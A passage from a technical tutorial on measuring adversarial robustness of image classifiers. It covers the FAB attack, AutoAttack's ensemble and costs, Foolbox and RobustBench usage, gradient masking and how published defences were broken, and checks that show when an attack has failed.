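PGD looks for the highest loss inside a box of fixed size. FAB (short for Fast Adaptive Boundary) has no box and tries to reach the decision boundary by the shortest route. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?*, describe its steps, which for one target class come to this:

1. Compute the difference between the correct logit and the target logit, and the gradient of that difference. Treat the difference as linear, so that the boundary between the two classes becomes a flat surface.
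2. Find the point on that surface nearest to the current point, and the point on it nearest to the original image. Move to a weighted average of the two, which keeps the search close to the original.
3. If the model misclassifies the new point, store it if it is the closest adversarial example so far. Then move part of the way back towards the original image and continue from there.

Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the ℓ∞ distance to the flat surface is the difference in logits divided by the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For the linear classifier from the first section, the point (0.3, 0.35) has a margin of 0.25 and the absolute weights sum to 3, so the distance is 0.25/3, or about 0.083. The formula is exact here because the classifier's boundary is flat.

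On the two-pixel network where FGSM failed, the attack takes two steps if we leave out the averaging. At (0.50, 0.40) the margin is 0.10 and its gradient is (−1, −1), so the boundary seems to be 0.10/2 = 0.05 away, at (0.55, 0.45). But the ReLU has turned on by then, and the true margin there is 0.06. The gradient is now (−1, 2), which puts the boundary another 0.06/3 = 0.02 away, at (0.57, 0.43). That point has a margin of exactly zero and is 0.07 from the original input. No point on the boundary is closer.

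AutoAttack counts a FAB result as a success only if the perturbed input is within ε of the original. Because FAB uses the gradient of the logits, it still works when the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, but it can fail completely when the logits' gradients are useless. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues (2020), in which the model's output jumps as the input changes, FAB caused no correctly classified image to be misclassified, so accuracy stayed at the clean value of 79.28%.

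### An image has to survive all four attacks

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. One of the CIFAR-10 models of Wang and Zhang (2019), with a clean accuracy of 92.82%, shows the effect. Croce and Hein ran each attack separately on all 10,000 test images at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 69.62% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 29.73% |
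| FAB, targeted | 29.10% |
| Square Attack | 66.77% |
| All four, image by image | 26.93% |

FAB, the best single attack, left 2,910 images correctly classified. The four attacks together left 2,693, because the other three succeeded on 217 images where FAB failed. Reporting the lowest of the four individual scores would therefore still overstate the adversarial accuracy by about 2 points.

The larger benefit is protection against one attack failing completely. On a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues (2020), Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while the targeted version reduced it to 0%. Across the deterministic models in the study, the largest gap to the best single attack was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for targeted Auto-PGD. Targeted Auto-PGD is therefore the best choice when there is only time to run one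 of the four.

### What a run costs

The program runs the attacks in the order listed and passes on only the images that are still correctly classified, so an image takes much less computation if the first attack succeeds than if it survives them all. Auto-PGD makes one forward and one backward pass per iteration. FAB makes about three passes per iteration, judging by the averages that Melis and colleagues measured. An image that survives therefore takes about 200 + 1,800 + 2,700 + 5,000 = 9,700 passes across the four attacks.

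The model of Carmon and colleagues (2019) correctly classifies 8,969 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set before any attack.

| Attack | Passes per surviving image | Images that reach it | Passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 200 | 8,969 | 1.8 million |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 1,800 | 6,174 | 11.1 million |
| FAB, targeted | 2,700 | at most 5,954 | 16.1 million |
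| Square Attack | 5,000 | at most 5,954 | 29.8 million |

The total is about 59 million passes, a slight overestimate because attacks succeed on some images partway through. Evaluating an undefended network would take at most 2 million, since the first attack would succeed on nearly every image.

Running time depends mostly on the size of the network. On one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, Melis and colleagues needed about 9 minutes per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for a small ResNet-18, 41 minutes for a WideResNet-28-10 and 101 minutes for a large vision transformer. At the same rates, 10,000 images would take about 1.5, 7 and 17 hours.

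### Testing 49 published models again

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-evaluate 49 deterministic models, 43 trained against ℓ∞ attacks and 6 against ℓ2 attacks. They used the original weights when available and otherwise retrained the model with its developers' released code. For 48 of the models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of those. The largest drop was on an MNIST model, from a published 64.25% to 0%.

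On the remaining model, AutoAttack gave an adversarial accuracy of 52.84%, 0.03 percentage points above the published figure. The published figure came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, which takes much more computation.

The new scores also changed the ranking. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the highest published accuracy was 68.7%, for a model by Zhang and Xu (2020). AutoAttack cut it to 36.45%, below the 44.04% of the model that Mądry and colleagues had trained two years earlier. Developers had often tested their own defences with attacks too weak to show whether the defences were an improvement.

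Some of the comparisons are inexact because a few papers reported accuracy on only part of the test set, and a retrained model can differ from the original. These two factors may explain differences of a percentage point or two, but they can't explain drops of 30 points.

A proof of robustness gives a better idea of how close AutoAttack's estimate is to true robust accuracy. One of the MNIST models, by Zhang and colleagues (2020), has a verified accuracy of 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so at most 64 of the 10,000 images can have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. The model was trained to make such proofs possible, and AutoAttack may miss more on other models.

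*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* shows that AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples. The paper's method repeatedly adds the attack that improves the ensemble most per extra iteration. Without being tuned to each model, these ensembles improved on the best known evaluation of 29 out of 45 defences from the RobustBench leaderboard.

### What each attack adds

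In 2025 Melis and colleagues measured how much each attack in AutoAttack contributes by running it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and recording the result after each attack. They tested three ordinary robust networks and a ResNet-18 with the defence of Xiao and colleagues, which masks the network's gradients. The table gives accuracies at ε = 8/255 with random starting points, and the last column gives the average number of passes per image for the WideResNet.

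| Attacks run so far | WideResNet | ResNet-18 | Transformer | Masked gradients | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% | 61.2% | 60.0% | 34.4% | 196 |
| + Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 23.3% | 1,440 |
| + FAB | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.0% | 23.3% | 3,290 |
| + Square Attack | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.0% | 13.7% | 6,683 |

On the three ordinary models, FAB and Square Attack together caused one more image out of 3,000 to be misclassified, although they used more than three quarters of the passes. On the fourth model, Square Attack lowered accuracy by nearly 10 points. Random starting points mostly changed the results by 0.1 points or less on the ordinary models.

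FAB adds little partly because it runs after targeted Auto-PGD and finds most of the same failures. When Croce and Hein ran the attacks separately, FAB came within a percentage point of targeted Auto-PGD on most CIFAR-10 models.

Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks on standard robust models, and the whole ensemble when the evaluator suspects gradient masking. But an evaluator may not suspect masking when it is present, and Square Attack is one way to detect it. Their study also covers only CIFAR-10, and Square Attack matters more on MNIST.

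As a compromise, an evaluator can run the Auto-PGD attacks on every image, then run FAB and Square Attack on a random sample of the images that Auto-PGD didn't break. If neither attack breaks any of 300 sampled images, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the two would break fewer than about 1% of the rest. If they break several, running them on all the remaining images is worth the time.

### Running AutoAttack

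The program expects a PyTorch model that returns logits and takes images with values between 0 and 1. Normalisation therefore has to happen inside the model. A run takes a few lines:

```python
from autoattack import AutoAttack

model.eval()
aa = AutoAttack(model, norm='Linf', eps=8/255,
                version='standard', log_path='aa_log.txt')
aa.seed = 0
x_adv = aa.run_standard_evaluation(x, y, bs=250)
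```

Calling `eval()` turns off behaviour meant only for training, such as randomly dropping units. The program prints the accuracy after each attack and returns the attacked images, which the evaluator should save for a separate check.

A second function, `run_standard_evaluation_individual`, runs every attack on every image and returns each attack's results separately. This takes more compute, but it shows how strong each attack is alone, as in the table for Wang and Zhang's model, while a sequential log shows only what each attack added to the ones before it.

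Croce and Hein provide three other versions:

- `plus` adds untargeted DLR and FAB runs, and gives each of the untargeted gradient attacks five restarts.
- `rand` is for models that make random choices. It runs two untargeted Auto-PGD attacks and averages the gradient over 20 computations at each step.
- `custom` lets the evaluator choose the attacks and their settings.

A report should say which version of AutoAttack it used, because "accuracy under AutoAttack" normally means the `standard` version. AutoAttack prints warnings when a model has features that may make that version unreliable.

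### The same measurement in Foolbox

Foolbox works with models written in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, so it suits comparisons between models from different frameworks. It also includes label-only attacks, which AutoAttack lacks. The evaluator first wraps the model in an object that records the valid range of inputs (the bounds) and any normalisation:

```python
import foolbox as fb

norm = dict(mean=[0.4914, 0.4822, 0.4465],
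            std=[0.2471, 0.2435, 0.2616], axis=-3)
fmodel = fb.PyTorchModel(model.eval(), bounds=(0, 1),
                         preprocessing=norm)
```

With these settings, ε applies to the original pixel values, as it should. The means and standard deviations are for CIFAR-10, and `axis=-3` specifies the colour channel dimension. If the network already normalises its inputs, as some RobustBench models do, the evaluator has to leave out `preprocessing`, or the images will be normalised twice.

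Foolbox catches some mistakes. Since version 3.3.3, its attacks have checked that inputs lie within the bounds, according to Safety CLI's copy of the change log. This exposes images that are already normalised, because many of their values fall outside 0 to 1. Widening the bounds to remove the error would be a mistake, since ε would then apply to normalised values. The wrapper also warns when a PyTorch model is still in training mode, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*.

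The next step is to run the attacks at several values of ε and combine them:

```python
eps = [2/255, 4/255, 8/255]
wrong = fmodel(x).argmax(-1) != y
wrong = wrong.repeat(len(eps), 1)

for attack in [fb.attacks.LinfPGD(steps=100),
               fb.attacks.LinfDeepFoolAttack()]:
    _, _, success = attack(fmodel, x, y, epsilons=eps)
    wrong = wrong | success

wrong = wrong.int().cummax(dim=0).values
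accuracy = 1 - wrong.float().mean(dim=1)
```

An attack returns the perturbed images, the same images clipped to within ε, and the array `success`, which has one row per ε and one column per image. An entry is true if the model misclassifies the clipped image. For each ε, the code marks an image as wrong if the model misclassifies the clean image or any attack succeeds on it. The mean of each resulting row is the share of errors, and subtracting it from 1 gives the adversarial accuracy over all inputs.

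Suppose there are five images and the model misclassifies the fifth before any attack. At one value of ε, the results might be:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | correct | correct | correct | correct | wrong | 80% |
| PGD | correct | wrong | correct | correct | wrong | 60% |
| DeepFool | wrong | correct | correct | correct | wrong | 60% |
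| Combined | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | wrong | 40% |

Taking the lower of the two attack scores would give 60%, but only two of the five images survived both attacks.

The line with `cummax` carries each success over to the larger values of ε, so that measured accuracy can't rise with ε.

These two attacks are only a demonstration and are much weaker than AutoAttack. Foolbox's PGD uses the cross-entropy loss by default, which can cause vanishing gradients. A serious test should also include an attack with a margin loss and one that doesn't use gradients.

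### Fixed ε or smallest distance

PGD, Auto-PGD and Square Attack search for a perturbation no larger than a given ε that causes an error. FAB, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that causes one. Foolbox accepts a list of ε values for both types, but it reruns PGD for each value and runs DeepFool only once.

A fixed-ε attack is usually better for testing a single standard limit, because it can use all its iterations at that limit. An attack that minimises distance has to get close to the true minimum. If an image's nearest adversarial example is 0.030 away but the attack finds one only at 0.033, the image is wrongly counted as robust at 8/255 (0.031).

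Comparing the two types is awkward, because papers usually report a success rate for one and a median distance for the other. Cinà and colleagues built their benchmark, AttackBench, to put both on the same scale. It wraps the model in a counter that stops each attack when it has used its allowance of forward and backward passes. It then draws the curve of accuracy against ε and compares the area under it with the area for the best known attack, which takes the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image:

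optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ·ε₀ − area for the best known attack)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest ε at which the best known attack brings accuracy to zero. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 1, and one that never succeeds below ε₀ scores 0.

For example, the linear classifier from the first section has a clean accuracy of 0.8 and its last point falls at ε = 0.267, so ρ·ε₀ is 0.213. The area under the exact curve is 0.127. The weak attack that moves only the first coordinate needs larger changes, and the area under its curve up to ε₀ is 0.163. The attack's optimality is (0.213 − 0.163)/(0.213 − 0.127), or about 0.58.

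An attack's AttackBench score depends on which attacks are in the benchmark. If all of them miss the same adversarial examples, the best attack still scores close to 1. AttackBench scores the best image an attack found, so the attack may do worse in a library that returns only the last image.

Implementations of the same attack can differ a lot, so it isn't enough to write "we used PGD" in a report. The evaluator should also give the library, version, loss, step size and number of steps. Before testing a new model, the evaluator can also run the same code on a public model with a known score to check that the results match.

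### Are the tools still maintained?

All three projects still work as references, but none of them shows much recent development.

- **AutoAttack.** The most recent change to its public code was in May 2024, according to a record last updated in September 2025. Croce and Hein no longer update the leaderboards in its documentation and refer readers to RobustBench.
- **Foolbox.** Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, counted no commits in the year to June 2026. The latest release, 3.3.4, was then more than two years old. Its developers list PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3 as the versions they test with, though they expect newer ones to work.
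- **RobustBench.** The latest change to its code that Ecosyste.ms had recorded by August 2025 was from March of that year.

AutoAttack's age matters less than it would for most software, because a fixed set of attacks keeps old and new scores comparable. A new version of PyTorch could still change how the attacks run. An evaluator can guard against this by recording the version of every package and first reproducing a published score, such as the 59.53% for Carmon and colleagues' model. Foolbox's age is a bigger drawback, because anyone who relies on its built-in attacks will miss newer and stronger ones.

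### RobustBench and its top scores

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to more than 120 models and offers over 80 of them for download in its Model Zoo. It accepts a defence only if it meets three conditions, which Croce and colleagues set because AutoAttack is less reliable without them:

- **The model's gradients with respect to its inputs are generally not zero.** This excludes, for example, a defence that rounds each pixel to a few levels, because its output doesn't respond to tiny changes.
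- **The model gives the same output every time it runs on the same input.** This excludes defences that add random noise.
- **The model doesn't solve an optimisation problem while classifying.** This excludes defences that first search for a cleaner version of the image.

Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Croce and colleagues in principle exempt methods that come with concrete proofs. A developer whose defence breaks the rules can still run AutoAttack on it, but the score isn't comparable with those on the leaderboard.

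The leaderboard is meant to show the lowest valid accuracy anyone has found. Researchers can submit results from adaptive attacks, and a result lower than the AutoAttack score replaces it. For one model by Gowal and colleagues (2020), AutoAttack gave 65.88%, but the leaderboard shows the 65.87% from the original paper.

On 22 May 2026, the top entries in the Model Zoo were:

| Test | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
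|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L (a transformer) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% scores 0% in both CIFAR-10 tests.

The top entry isn't necessarily the best model, because developers have to submit their models to be listed. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 74.97% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, 86.06% in the ℓ2 test and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. All three are higher than the scores in the table, but their models aren't in the Model Zoo, and neither is the model that scored 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison.

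Small leads on the leaderboard mean little. The second ImageNet model scores 59.56%, 0.12 points behind the first. The evaluation command that Croce and colleagues give for ImageNet uses 5,000 images, so a gap of that size is six images.

### What shortcuts do to comparability

A full run can take most of a day, so evaluators often use fewer images or a weaker attack. Using fewer images can raise or lower the measured accuracy, but a weaker attack can only raise it, apart from random variation between runs.

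The tutorial by Croce and colleagues shows both effects on 50 CIFAR-10 images and the model of Carmon and colleagues. Foolbox's PGD leaves 29 images correctly classified, or 58%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy leaves 27, and adding Auto-PGD with the DLR loss leaves 26, or 52%. The standard version, which runs four attacks, gives 59.53% on all 10,000 images. The two-attack score can only be lower because these 50 images are harder than average. The margin of error for 50 images is about ±14 points. PGD's 58% is close to the full score only because the harder images offset the weakness of the attack.

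Developers can use weaker attacks to choose between versions of a model, as long as they run the full test on the final one. Wu and colleagues used 40 steps of PGD to decide how much generated training data to use, and AutoAttack for their main results. Scores from the two attacks aren't comparable. One of their models scored 73.52% under PGD after 1,000 passes through the training data, while a model of the same size with twice as much training scored 71.31% under AutoAttack. A reader who compared these figures directly might conclude that longer training made the model less robust.

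Auto-PGD's step-size schedule depends on the total number of iterations, so a 50-iteration run is not the same as the first half of a 100-iteration run. More computation can also lower the measured accuracy. Against the defence of Xiao and colleagues, Square Attack left an accuracy of 20.44% with the standard 5,000 queries, and 8.0% on a sample of 500 images with 10,000 queries and ten restarts. A stronger attack gives a better estimate of a model's robustness, but it is unfair to rank that model against others tested only with the standard version.

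A shortened test is still useful if the report describes it exactly, for example as "Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and targeted DLR, 100 iterations, 1,000 random test images". To compare a new model with a published one, the evaluator can download the published model and run the same shortened test on both, using the same images. Even then, the shortened attack may miss more failures on one model than on the other.

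## How a score comes out too high and how to detect it

Even a full run of AutoAttack can greatly overestimate a model's adversarial accuracy. An attack may fail because an image has no adversarial example or because something about the model stops the attack from finding one, and the measured accuracy is the same in both cases. The most common obstacle is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't help the attack find them.

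### Three ways to lose the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three kinds of defence that cause gradient masking by design and gives a way to bypass each.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, either because the model contains a step with no useful derivative or because of numerical errors. For example, some defences round pixel values before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) solves this by running the real model forwards, including the rounding, but replacing the rounding with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For steps that change images only slightly, such as rounding and JPEG compression, the identity function, which returns its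 input unchanged, is usually close enough.

Suppose the linear classifier from the first section rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.05. At the point (0.3, 0.35), the true gradient of the margin is zero. If the attack replaces the rounding with the identity function when it computes the gradient, it gets (2, −1), so it lowers the first input by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. Rounding leaves the new point, (0.2, 0.45), unchanged, and the margin there is −0.05, so the attack succeeds.

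An attack that computes gradients using a differentiable substitute for a defence's non-differentiable step still has to run the real step in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both passes, the attack failed completely on one defence and was many times weaker on another.

**Stochastic gradients** come from models that make random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount. The gradient differs from run to run, so a step that helps the attack with one random choice may hurt it with the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) addresses this by computing the gradient several times at the same point and following the average. Averaging 20 independent gradients shrinks the random part to about 22% of its size (1/√20) and keeps the part shared by all runs.

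PGD can break some randomised models without any averaging. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that it broke randomised ensembles of ordinary networks with the same architecture because the same adversarial examples worked on all of the networks. PGD could fail against ensembles of more diverse networks, but AutoAttack still worked on them.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** shrink towards zero or grow extremely large during backpropagation through a very long computation, such as a defence that repeatedly adjusts an image before classifying it. The attack can avoid this computation by searching only among images that the adjustment would leave unchanged, or by using BPDA to skip it in the backward pass. A gradient can also vanish in the loss itself, for example when very large logits drive the cross-entropy to zero, and the attack then needs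 a different loss.

### Two rounds of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues applied these remedies to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proofs. Seven relied on faulty gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. The table shows four results at ε = 0.031.

| Defence | Earlier accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
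|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves each image towards more typical ones (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |

The 30% in the last row is well below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model kept without any encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack that supplied the training examples, so the network never learned to resist strong attacks. The two defences that didn't rely on faulty gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce their accuracy below the reported figures.

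By 2020, nearly every paper on a new defence included an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, mostly with known techniques. The developers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, but had not adapted the attack to the new defence.

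One of the thirteen defences rejects an image if its logits change in an unusual way when noise is added. Its developers tested it with an attack that averaged over the noise, as EOT requires, but maximised the usual loss. Maximising that loss produced wrong answers with abnormally high confidence, which the defence could easily detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead pushed each image's logits towards those of an ordinary image from another class. With averaging added, this attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the images.

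### A loss that hides every failure

The CIFAR-10 model of Pang and colleagues turns an image into a list of numbers and chooses the class whose fixed reference point is nearest. Its accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under the targeted version. Tramèr and colleagues found that the model's largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. With a gap that wide, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.

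Rescaling the logits was only a partial remedy, lowering accuracy from 24% to 18% in these tests. Dropping cross-entropy and moving each image directly towards the reference point of each wrong class in turn then brought accuracy below 0.5%.

The developers had reported 31.4% accuracy, so their own attacks were much better than cross-entropy alone but still failed on nearly a third of the test images. Square Attack left accuracy at 35.82%. Anyone who had run both Square Attack and the cross-entropy attack would have seen that Square Attack left accuracy more than 50 points lower, even though it uses no gradients and would normally be the weaker attack.

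### Random models and how to count their answers

JEM-10, by Grathwohl and colleagues (2020), cleans up an image in ten partly random steps before classifying it, while a related version, JEM-0, skips these steps. Croce and Hein found that randomness affected JEM-0 little, so they attacked it without averaging and then tested the resulting images on JEM-10.

| Model | Reported accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy found |
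|---|---|---|
| JEM-0 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| JEM-10 | 47.6% | 9.92% |

The reported figures are estimates based on the developers' published results at other values of ε. They suggest that the ten cleaning steps add about 28 points of robustness, but under the stronger attack the steps add less than 4. The cleaning mainly made the model harder to attack directly.

For most other randomized models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. This reduced accuracy from a reported 52.8% to 26.3% on ME-Net (Yang and colleagues, 2019), which randomly drops some of each image's pixels and then reconstructs the image.

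When a model's output is random, the evaluator also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Suppose an altered image fools the model on 20% of runs. The model will probably classify it correctly in a single test, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of causing at least one error. Croce and Hein average the accuracy over five runs. Athalye and colleagues also tried a rule that favours the defence, counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten runs, and the random resizing defence still had 0% accuracy. The choice can matter even without an attack. Tramèr and colleagues found a classifier that misclassified 5% to 10% of unmodified images by chance, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong.

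### Where AutoAttack is too optimistic

AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all defence (Xiao and colleagues, 2020) from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%. The second figure is still too high, since a longer run of Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0%.

One defence keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which values are kept, making the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient describes only the stretch that the current point is on, not what lies beyond the next jump.

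They therefore estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with the same defence, which was a different network from the one AutoAttack had tested. Its accuracy fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. The attack needs about 2 million perturbed copies per image, roughly 200 times as many passes as AutoAttack makes on an image it fails to break. As with thermometer encoding, combining the defence with adversarial training gave weaker protection than adversarial training alone.

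A more recent case is "ensemble everything everywhere", the 2024 defence whose first re-evaluation contained a bug. The defence combines its layers' predictions with a function called CrossMax, which subtracts the highest score in each layer, then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class, and then takes the third-highest result for each class.

Zhang and colleagues strengthened their corrected attack one change at a time, on 100 images from each dataset at 8/255:

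| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + examples made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + margin loss, more averaging and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with a simple mean while building the attack gave the largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attackers made adversarial examples for this easier model, then tested them on the real defence. Complete replacement had failed in earlier tests by Athalye and colleagues, but it worked here because the two models made similar mistakes.

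The defence had also looked credible because when an attacker started from a blank image and optimised it without limit to make the model classify it as a "cat", the result had visible cat-like features. Many robust models behave this way, so the developers took it as evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can have gradients that make sense to people and still fail under small changes.

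### Purification with diffusion models

Purification defences try to remove the attacker's changes before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. The best-known ones use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. They add noise meant to mask the adversarial changes, then use the diffusion model to denoise the image. The original work on one such defence, DiffPure, reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

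Diffusion-based purifiers are hard to test because they combine randomness with a very long computation. BPDA with the identity function doesn't solve the problem, because diffusion models change even clean images considerably. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared them with blurring and JPEG compression, which leave a clean image nearly unchanged, so the identity is a good substitute for those two purifiers.

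*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests diffusion-based purification against attacks that can take the defence's random choices into account. It concludes that these defences depend on randomness to avoid effective attacks and do little to remove the perturbation itself.

Kassis and colleagues (2025) went further with a set of attacks called DiffBreak. According to Talluri's summary of their work in *AUTO-ART* (2026), earlier tests had relied on approximate gradients and too few random runs. With correct gradients and enough runs, robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies. Talluri recommends at least 50 random runs in future tests.

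*TARO* (2026) tested a version of DiffPure and a simpler one-step purifier on CIFAR-10 against one of the DiffBreak attacks, which makes smooth, low-frequency changes that a diffusion model has trouble removing. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for both. But this attack limits how different the image looks instead of keeping every pixel within 8/255. The drop from 70.64% to 0.0% therefore shows that DiffPure fails against other changes designed to look small, but not how much accuracy it would keep at the standard limit. *TARO* also proposes a new purifier that did much better under the same attack, though so far that result comes only from its developers.

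### Checks for a failed attack

Most of the failures above left signs an evaluator could have noticed. The checks in the table need little extra code, and most come from a list by Athalye and colleagues.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raise ε until the attacker can replace the whole image | Accuracy stays above zero | About 40% at ε = 0.5 for a defence based on error-correcting codes |
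| Add steps and restarts | Accuracy keeps falling | PGD with 500 steps went 8 points below AutoAttack on "ensemble everything everywhere" |
| Run an attack that uses only scores | It beats the gradient attack | 35.82% against 89.48% for the model of Pang and colleagues |
| Transfer examples from another model | They beat the direct attack | 67% against 80% for thermometer encoding with adversarial training |
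| Compare FGSM with PGD | One step beats many | The phishing detector on which PGD's steps were too small |
| Try 100,000 or so random points per image | They include errors that PGD missed | Random trials cut an MNIST defence below 50% when standard attacks had failed |

**Large ε.** At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so a successful attack should reduce accuracy to chance or lower. Verma and Swami (2019) still measured about 40% at that ε for their error-correcting defence, but took the falling curve of accuracy against ε as evidence that their gradients were sound. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the code, which lost numerical precision by taking logarithms of values that had already passed through a squashing function. Removing those steps and using a margin loss cut accuracy at ε = 0.031 from a reported 57% to under 20%. Targeted runs,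 restarts and keeping the best point from each run brought it below 5%.

A score that levels off as the attack takes more steps is reassuring only if the gradient isn't zero, so the evaluator should also try another loss.

If Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's output scores, fools the classifier more often than gradient attacks do on CIFAR-10, that is a strong sign that the gradient attacks are failing, because they normally do better on that dataset. The same result is weaker evidence on MNIST, where Square Attack is often the strongest attack.

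**AutoAttack's warnings.** AutoAttack warns the user if the model's answers vary between runs, which calls for the `rand` version. It also warns if the outputs look like probabilities instead of logits, which the user can fix by changing the model's output. Three other warnings mean that the standard score is probably too high and that the model needs testing with an adaptive attack. They appear if some gradients are zero, if the model seems to run an optimisation while classifying, or if Square Attack still finds errors after the gradient attacks.

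*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a random model built from coupled oscillators, under AutoAttack's `rand` version. Two checks gave no sign of a problem. Accuracy under PGD levelled off, at 79.80%, 77.90%, 76.51% and 76.10% with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, and accuracy under Square Attack was 81.81%, higher than under the gradient attacks, as expected. But adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered accuracy to 70.59%, which suggests that the reported score is too high.

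Those examples were within the same limit, so 70.59% is the better estimate, though the researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower it further. They still present 76.63% as an improvement of more than 5 points over a diffusion purifier at 71.29%, even though the transfer result of 70.59% is below the purifier's score.

A more direct check is to test the attack on a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann and colleagues proposed replacing the model's last layer with one trained so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack that fails to find these planted examples is too weak to trust on the real model. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the attack used in the original evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere", and it found the planted examples for only 60% of the images.

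A plot of the loss around an image showed that randomness was part of the problem and that averaging would help. The surface was covered in spikes, became much smoother when the random choices were fixed, and became partly smooth when the loss was averaged over those choices.

Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a score is accurate, because the checks catch only known ways for an attack to fail, and a new defence may make attacks fail in a new way.

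### Standard suites or adaptive attacks?

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. It needs no tuning, so the result depends much less on the evaluator's skill. For 48 of 49 models, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. It also tests every model the same way, whereas the strength of an adaptive attack depends on the skill and time of the person who wrote it. A defence can therefore appear stronger because its attacker gave up sooner. Almost all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed an adaptive attack by their own developers, who had little reason to keep looking for failures.

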